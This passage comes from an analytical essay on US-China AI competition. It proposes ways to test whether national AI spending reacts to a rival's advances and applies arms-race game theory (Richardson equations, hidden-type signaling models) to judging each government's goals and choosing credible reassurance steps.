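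DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is hard to use as evidence that one state's spending responds to another's, because too much happened at once. One day after the release, the White House announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers. Annual data could make Stargate look like a response to R1, but a project that large takes more than a day to arrange.

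DeepSeek built R1 with H800 chips, which Nvidia made to comply with earlier export rules. The release therefore suggested both that China was closer to the United States in AI than many Americans had thought and that good models could be built with less advanced hardware. If American spending rose afterward, the cause could have been fear of China or the hope of cheaper and more profitable AI.

A comparison group can help with this problem. The method of *difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in a group that an event did not affect from the change in a group that it did. In 2018, the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a program that investigated Chinese researchers in the United States. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) uses the method to measure the program's effect on scientists' annual funding and on how far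 they change research topics. The same approach could work for AI budgets.

### A test that could separate the views

A better test would compare spending on programs that a rival's progress should affect with spending on similar programs that it should not. For example, American military AI could be compared with American medical AI, since both face the same chip prices and national economy. A second comparison, with a country outside the rivalry, would help account for the possibility that a new technique is more useful to armed forces than to hospitals.

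Suppose that after news of a Chinese advance, American spending grows by 30% on military AI and 20% on medical AI, while the outside country's spending grows by 18% and 15%. The rivalry would then account for (30 − 20) − (18 − 15) = 7 percentage points of the growth in American military AI spending. This assumes that the gap between military and medical growth would otherwise have changed equally in both countries. An analyst can partly check this by seeing whether the gap changed equally in the years before the news.

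The test needs amounts of money rather than shares of a world total, with government budgets separate from company investment. Chinese provinces could add more observations. To study start-ups, *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) collected 3,231 AI-related policies that provincial governments issued between 2011 and 2020. Mainland China has 31 provinces and equivalent regions, so ten years of such data give 310 observations instead of the ten from China as a whole. However, policy counts don't measure spending, and provinces may all be following the same instructions from Beijing.

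A company can change its investment plans within a quarter, while a government may need a year or two to pass a new budget. An analyst should date government spending by when officials approved it and follow it for about four years, the period over which NATO allies responded to American spending increases. The best events to study would reveal something about the rival without changing the cost or usefulness of AI, such as a leaked military budget or a revised intelligence estimate. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model would be a poor choice because it also changed the cost or usefulness of AI, and so would export controls, which directly change what China can buy.

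The analyst should also publish the list of events and measures before looking at the results, to rule out trying different versions until one gives the expected answer, which Smith warns about. The number of events matters more than the number of programs, because the same news reaches every program in a country. If there were no reaction, exposed programs would outgrow the others after about half of the events, and would do so after at least seven out of eight only 3.5% of the time. Eight well-chosen events could therefore be more informative than ten annual budgets.

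The views predict different results. In the first two columns below, a rise or fall means a change in exposed programs beyond that in the comparison programs:

| View | Follower narrows the gap: leader's spending | Leader widens the gap: follower's spending | Expected profits from AI fall: total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-reaction | Rises | Rises | Falls, but reaction keeps up part of it |
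| Domestic | No extra change | No extra change | Falls sharply |
| Finish-line | Usually rises | Falls if the race looks lost | Holds up while the prize seems within reach |
| Endless competition | Usually rises | Falls in some models and rises in others | Holds up while the rivals are close |

American advances are more informative than Chinese ones because only American advances can distinguish the action-reaction view from the finish-line view. Analysts should therefore test American and Chinese advances separately.

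The stopping view makes no prediction about yearly spending, so testing it would take another kind of event, such as one country verifiably halting its most advanced AI work. On the stopping view, a rival that wanted to stop would then do so too, while on the domestic view it would carry on as before. The finish-line and endless-competition views are harder to tell apart, because in both of them effort depends on the gap between the countries. Their predictions would differ clearly only after a breakthrough that one side had regarded as the finish, when the race would end on the finish-line view and continue on the other.

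If exposed programs showed no extra change, that would count against the action-reaction view, but it would not prove the domestic view. Rivalry could still be driving the spending, as in the earlier example where each country built 100 units regardless of how many its rival had. A fall in expected profits would help distinguish rivalry from domestic motives. If governments then replaced the lost money in military programs but not in medical ones, rivalry would be the more likely explanation.

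## What if a state does not know what its rival wants?

Even if a test showed that American AI spending responds to Chinese advances, it would not show what American officials think China is trying to achieve, and the right response depends on China's goals. A state can be unsure what its rival can do, what it is spending, or what it wants. Emery-Xu and colleagues model doubts about capability, and better financial accounts would reduce doubts about spending. Goals are harder to determine. Satellite images can show that a state has built a data center but not why, and a new leader can change the purpose of an existing one.

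### Why Richardson's equations leave out doubt

Richardson's equations have no term for what a state believes about its rival. If country A thinks B is dangerous, that shows up only in A's reaction coefficient, *k*, and its grievance term, *g*. Both are fixed, so A would react the same way even if B proved that it wanted only to be safe.

A modeler can add beliefs by hand. Suppose each country's reaction coefficient would be 0.1 if it were sure its rival wanted only safety and 0.5 if it were sure its rival wanted to dominate. If it puts the probability of the second at *p*, it uses the average:

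k = 0.1 + 0.4p

With the earlier example's fatigue coefficient of 0.4 and grievance of 10, both countries settle at 50 units when *p* is 25%, at 100 when it is 50%, and at 500 when it is 70%. Above 75% there is no stable level. A change of opinion can therefore start a runaway race even if neither country's circumstances have changed.

This patch does not explain where the opinion comes from, or how it should change when the rival builds more. Economists and political scientists address both questions with games in which each player's type is hidden from the others.

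### A stag hunt with a hidden type

Take a stag hunt with these payoffs, A's first:

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that B is either an ordinary state with these payoffs or a committed one that arms whatever A does, like the firm that never stops in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A puts the chance that B is committed at *q*. If an ordinary B would restrain, A's expected payoffs are:

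Restrain: 4(1 − q) + 0q = 4 − 4q

Arm: 3(1 − q) + 1q = 3 − 2q

Restraint has a higher expected payoff than arming only if *q*, the probability that the rival arms, is below one half. When *q* is 30%, the expected payoff is 2.8 for restraint and 2.4 for arming. When *q* is 60%, it is 1.6 for restraint and 1.8 for arming. If the payoff for restraint while the rival arms were −4 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one sixth.

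A low *q*, the chance that B is committed to arming, is not enough for peace, because an ordinary B may arm out of fear. If A puts *q* at 30% but expects an ordinary B to arm half the time, A faces a 65% chance of an armed rival and should arm too.

### How a few committed states can make everyone arm

That fear can feed on itself. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two governments that decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons. Each has its own cost of arming, *c*, which the other cannot see. This covers more than money. A leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons has a low cost, and one who would rather spend on reducing poverty has a high one. A's payoffs are:

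| | B arms | B restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A arms** | −c | μ − c |
| **A restrains** | −d | 0 |

Here *μ* is the gain from being the only one with the weapons, and *d* is the loss from being the only one without them. A government whose cost is below *μ* is committed, since it would arm even against a rival that was sure to restrain. Any other government arms only if it is worried enough. If it puts the chance that its rival will arm at *p*, it arms when:

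c < (1 − p)μ + pd

Suppose that *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.4, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 5% of governments are committed. But a 5% chance of facing an armed rival makes arming worthwhile for any government with a cost below 0.88, which is 11% of them. Each government can work this out, so the chance of facing an armed rival is at least 11%, which raises the share that arms to 18%. Repeating the calculation gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and then 100%, so every government arms even though 95% of them would most prefer that neither side did.

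Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever the *multiplier condition* holds. The condition requires that, for every cost *c*, *d* times the share of governments with costs below *c* is at least *c*. This means there are always enough slightly more reluctant governments for the fear to spread to.

Without those intermediate cases, arming does not spread. If 5% of governments were committed and all the others had costs between 4 and 8, the same 5% risk would justify arming only up to a cost of 0.88, so none of the others would arm. The number of committed governments therefore matters less than the number that might be a little more aggressive than they seem. Models with just two types, such as the stag hunt above, leave out these governments and so tend to make distrust look less dangerous.

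A committed government may have peaceful motives. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a private benefit from arming has the same effect as a lower cost. If a country's companies expect large profits from AI, its government may be set on building it whatever the rival does. A rival that fears the military uses of that AI faces the same problem as it would if the motive were hostile.

The spread also fails if one government's cost is public knowledge. In the example, if everyone knew that B's cost was above 0.88, as it is for 89% of governments, B could show restraint, and so could A if it was not committed. It may therefore be enough for one of the two countries to be transparent.

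### When talk helps

Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can be useful in this model, even though every government wants its rivals to show restraint and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful.

Before deciding whether to arm, each government announces that it is a "hawk" or a "dove". The very tough governments, which have the lowest costs of arming, pretend to be doves so that they can arm against a trusting rival. The normal ones, with high costs, also say "dove" and mean it. The fairly tough ones in between say "hawk". They mainly want to avoid a mismatch, in which only one side arms, and saying "hawk" ensures that they will know what the other side will do.

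What happens next depends on the pair of messages:

| Messages | Result |
|---|---|
| Two hawks | Neither arms, because each now knows the other is not committed |
| A hawk and a dove | Both arm |
| Two doves | Normal governments restrain and very tough ones arm |

Two normal governments can trust each other more after this exchange because the fairly tough ones have identified themselves. Fear would otherwise have spread through these intermediate cases.

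In the example above, with 5% of governments committed, the model has an equilibrium in which neither side arms 44% of the time, both arm 32% of the time, and a very tough government arms alone against a normal one the remaining 24% of the time. Without talk, both would always arm. If only 0.5% of governments are committed, both sides can avoid arming 73% of the time. Talk may not help, though, because there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages and arm.

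Baliga and Sjöström find all three strategies in history. Before the First World War, Britain sincerely offered to pause battleship building, and Germany responded hawkishly. In 1935, Hitler signed an agreement he did not intend to keep, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but later reached successful arms control agreements with it.

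### When building reveals hostility

A government also learns from what its rival builds. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that arms spirals occurred partly because governments did not understand them. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) showed that a build-up can make even a rational rival more suspicious.

In Andrew Kydd's model, states are either greedy or security seekers, and either trusting or fearful. Greedy states have an obvious reason to build, but fearful security seekers may build too, so an observer has to judge how many of the states that build are merely afraid.

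Suppose country A puts the chance that B is greedy at 40%. Greedy states always build, and security seekers build only under certain conditions. If A then sees B building, it should revise its estimate by Bayes' rule:

| Share of security seekers that would also build | A's new estimate that B is greedy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 100% | 40% |

In the stag hunt above, A would restrain at 43% but not at 57%. So the effect of a build-up depends on what A thinks a harmless B would have done. If A is sure of its own good intentions and assumes that B is sure of them too, it will expect a harmless B to feel safe and hold back, and will take almost any build-up as proof of greed. Kydd's model allows for this by making each state uncertain about its rival's fears as well as its goals.

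Building commercial AI reveals little about a country's goals, because a country with no hostile intentions would still build data centers if they were profitable. A secret military program that made no commercial sense would reveal more.

Kydd finds that weak states, and those for which an arms race or a war would be very costly, are the most likely to hold back in order to show that they are peaceful.

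Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, models the hawk's view of arms races. Two states know they want opposite things. They bargain over a disputed good, arm, and bargain again under the threat of war. The only uncertainty is whether one of them is rich enough to sustain a large build-up. If that state demands more and its rival doubts its strength, the rival refuses and an arms race follows. A rich state arms enough to force a change, while a poor one arms only enough to protect what it has. The build-up shows how strong the state is, and the two can then reach a bargain without a war.

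In this model, a state learns nothing about its rival's hostility from what the rival builds, because it never doubted that hostility. An American official who already believes that Beijing wants to overturn the existing order would learn from a new Chinese data center only what China can afford. An official who is unsure of Beijing's aims might become more afraid after seeing the same data center, and could respond quite differently.

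### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The American government says openly that it wants to lead. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted by Asia Times. The winner is expected to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In the foreword, quoted by Computer Weekly, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025) writes in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treats such dominance as a foundation of national security.

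Trump has kept up this language, insisting in September 2026 that the United States was leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so", Rendall and colleagues report. In November, he rejected global AI regulation at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

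American rhetoric does not establish what the US government would count as winning. The same words could describe a plan to dominate the market for AI or a plan to build superintelligence first. American policy has also been less consistent than the rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If the government expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the world, it would probably not let its rival buy the hardware.

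China's official plans put more weight on using AI. Its 2017 national plan did aim to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, but the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is about spreading AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the different direction of Chinese developers to both Beijing's policies and constraints on the industry.

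Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, based on its public statements and behavior. They also see less secrecy and less control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in making the threat look large.

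Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China wants to reshape the world order and that its goals are fundamentally at odds with American ones, citing its investment in military technology and its planning for an invasion of Taiwan. In their view, China proposes international AI rules because it intends to break them and expects the United States to obey them. They also argue that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them.

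That last argument is strong because it does not depend on China being hostile. Any country that is behind has a reason to propose a limit on the leader, so the proposal is little evidence of its goals. A record of broken agreements would also be real evidence about China's type, but the claim that China would cheat on an AI treaty rests on trade disputes and on what Germany and the Soviet Union did, which is indirect evidence about China. Plans to take Taiwan would not show that China wants to reach superintelligence first, because a country can have large territorial ambitions and still think that the best use of AI is in its factories.

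The case for a less ambitious China is also open to doubt, because China has far less computing power than the United States and might concentrate on applications even if it badly wanted to build the most advanced models. The H200 sales may offer a partial test. If Chinese developers got many more advanced chips and used most of them to run existing models, that would support the view that adoption is the goal. If they used them for ever larger training runs, that would suggest a shortage of chips had been holding them back.

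### If the two countries want different things

Suppose the United States mainly wants the most advanced models and China mainly wants AI in every factory and phone. In Richardson's equations, *x* and *y* would then measure different things, such as American spending on frontier models and Chinese spending on adoption. The reaction coefficient *k* would have to convert one into the other, and its value would depend on what American officials thought the Chinese spending was for.

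Imagine that China holds 20 units of frontier AI and 80 units of equipment for everyday use, and keeps both constant. American officials treat a fraction *m* of the everyday equipment as part of a frontier program. With the coefficients from the earlier example, American frontier AI follows:

dx/dt = 0.3(20 + 80m) − 0.4x + 10

If American officials make no mistake (*m* = 0), the United States settles at 40 units. If they count everything as frontier AI, it settles at 100. China behaves the same way in both cases, so the extra 60 units, most of the American build-up, come from the mistaken belief that China is racing.

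This fraction differs from the conversion share, which is how much civilian AI could serve military purposes. Errors in estimating the two can add up. An official might mistake a data center that serves shoppers for one that trains frontier models, and then overestimate how useful frontier models would be in a war.

China could make a similar mistake about American spending. Many American data centers serve paying customers, but the Action Plan's talk of dominance could lead Chinese officials to see them as part of a bid for supremacy. A researcher who compared only the two countries' frontier spending would miss both errors, because neither country would be responding to the other's actual frontier spending.

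Rival states can interpret the same event very differently, as they did with DeepSeek's R1. Liu and Widder found that American official texts treated R1 as evidence that the chip export controls were leaking. China's state news agency treated it as evidence that the controls had failed and accused the United States of trying to strangle Chinese industry. American officials argued for building data centers faster, even though R1's efficiency might have been a reason to build fewer.

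Different goals could also make conflict easier to avoid. Two countries that want different things can both succeed, and each might accept limits on what it values less. For instance, China might agree to a cap on the largest training runs if it kept access to useful models. But the goals are not entirely separate, because companies need advanced models to build good applications, and revenue from applications helps pay for the next models. Goals can also change. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race may yet draw China into one.

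### Which signals would be informative

Most of the evidence above consists of statements, which a government can make whatever its aims. In November 2026, Xi called on both countries to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, both normal and very tough governments send conciliatory messages like this one. Xi's statement is therefore consistent with both Rendall and colleagues' picture of China and Dodge and Hochberg's.

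Trump's language is closer to the hawkish message, which comes from governments that are not committed to arming. When one side sends a hawkish message and the other a dovish one, both arm. The comparison is loose because the model's messages have only one audience, while presidents also speak to voters, companies and allies. Still, it suggests that neither tough talk nor soft talk proves whether a government would stop.

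A signal is more convincing if a hostile government would lose more by sending it than a peaceful one would. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses a two-round version of Kydd's theory. In the main round, a benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it alone defects, 0 if both defect and −1 if it alone cooperates. A hostile state gets 2 if it alone defects and 1 if both cooperate. The first round is a trial whose payoffs are all multiplied by *α*, its size relative to the main round. Trust, *t*, is the probability that the rival is benign.

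If only benign states cooperate in the trial, it reveals each side's type. A hostile state that defects gets 2αt and nothing later. If it pretends to be benign, it gets α(2t − 1) in the trial and 2t from betraying benign rivals afterward. It therefore defects at once if α is above 2t. A benign state that cooperates gets α(3t − 1) in the trial and 2t later, and one that defects gets only αt. It therefore cooperates if α is below 2t/(1 − 2t), when trust is under one half. The trial works when:

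2t < α < 2t/(1 − 2t)

With trust of 20%, the trial has to be between 40% and 67% as important as the main issue, and with trust of 10%, between 20% and 25%. If the trial matters too little, a hostile state will fake cooperation, and if it matters too much, a benign one will not take the risk. Greater distrust requires a smaller first step and, with these payoffs, leaves less room for error in choosing it.

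Yoder and Haynes tested this game in the laboratory. Signals worked best at moderate stakes, as the theory predicts, but the effect was much smaller than expected. Benign players remained unsure of each other even under the best conditions, and low initial trust made cooperation much harder. If governments behave like these subjects, a single well-chosen gesture will probably not be enough to reassure a rival.

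No one has tested such signals for AI. The table gives a rough judgment of some possible steps:

| Step | Cost if the government wants only safety | Cost if it wants dominance | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling for cooperation | Almost none | Almost none | Very little |
| Sharing testing methods and incident alerts | Small | Small | Little |
| Releasing its best models' weights | Some revenue and secrecy | Much of its lead | Something, unless it is behind and wants users |
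| Delaying its largest training run, with inspection | Some progress | Time in a race it wants to win | A fair amount |
| Accepting inspectors and a lasting cap on training runs | Secrecy, and safety if the rival cheats | The means to dominate | A great deal |

The two governments have planned an incident channel, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the sharing of testing methods. Both measures may well prevent accidents, but a government bent on dominance could accept them, so acceptance would reveal little about a rival's aims. Two governments that distrust each other are unlikely to begin with a lasting cap. A delay of a few months, with inspections, seems closer to the moderate stakes that the theory recommends.

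Dodge and Hochberg think such inspections are impossible because the models are proprietary. A delay in one very large training run may be easier to check than a ban on a type of model, since the largest data centers are visible in satellite images. But if the US government paused only a government project while American companies kept training larger models, the Chinese government would learn very little about American goals.
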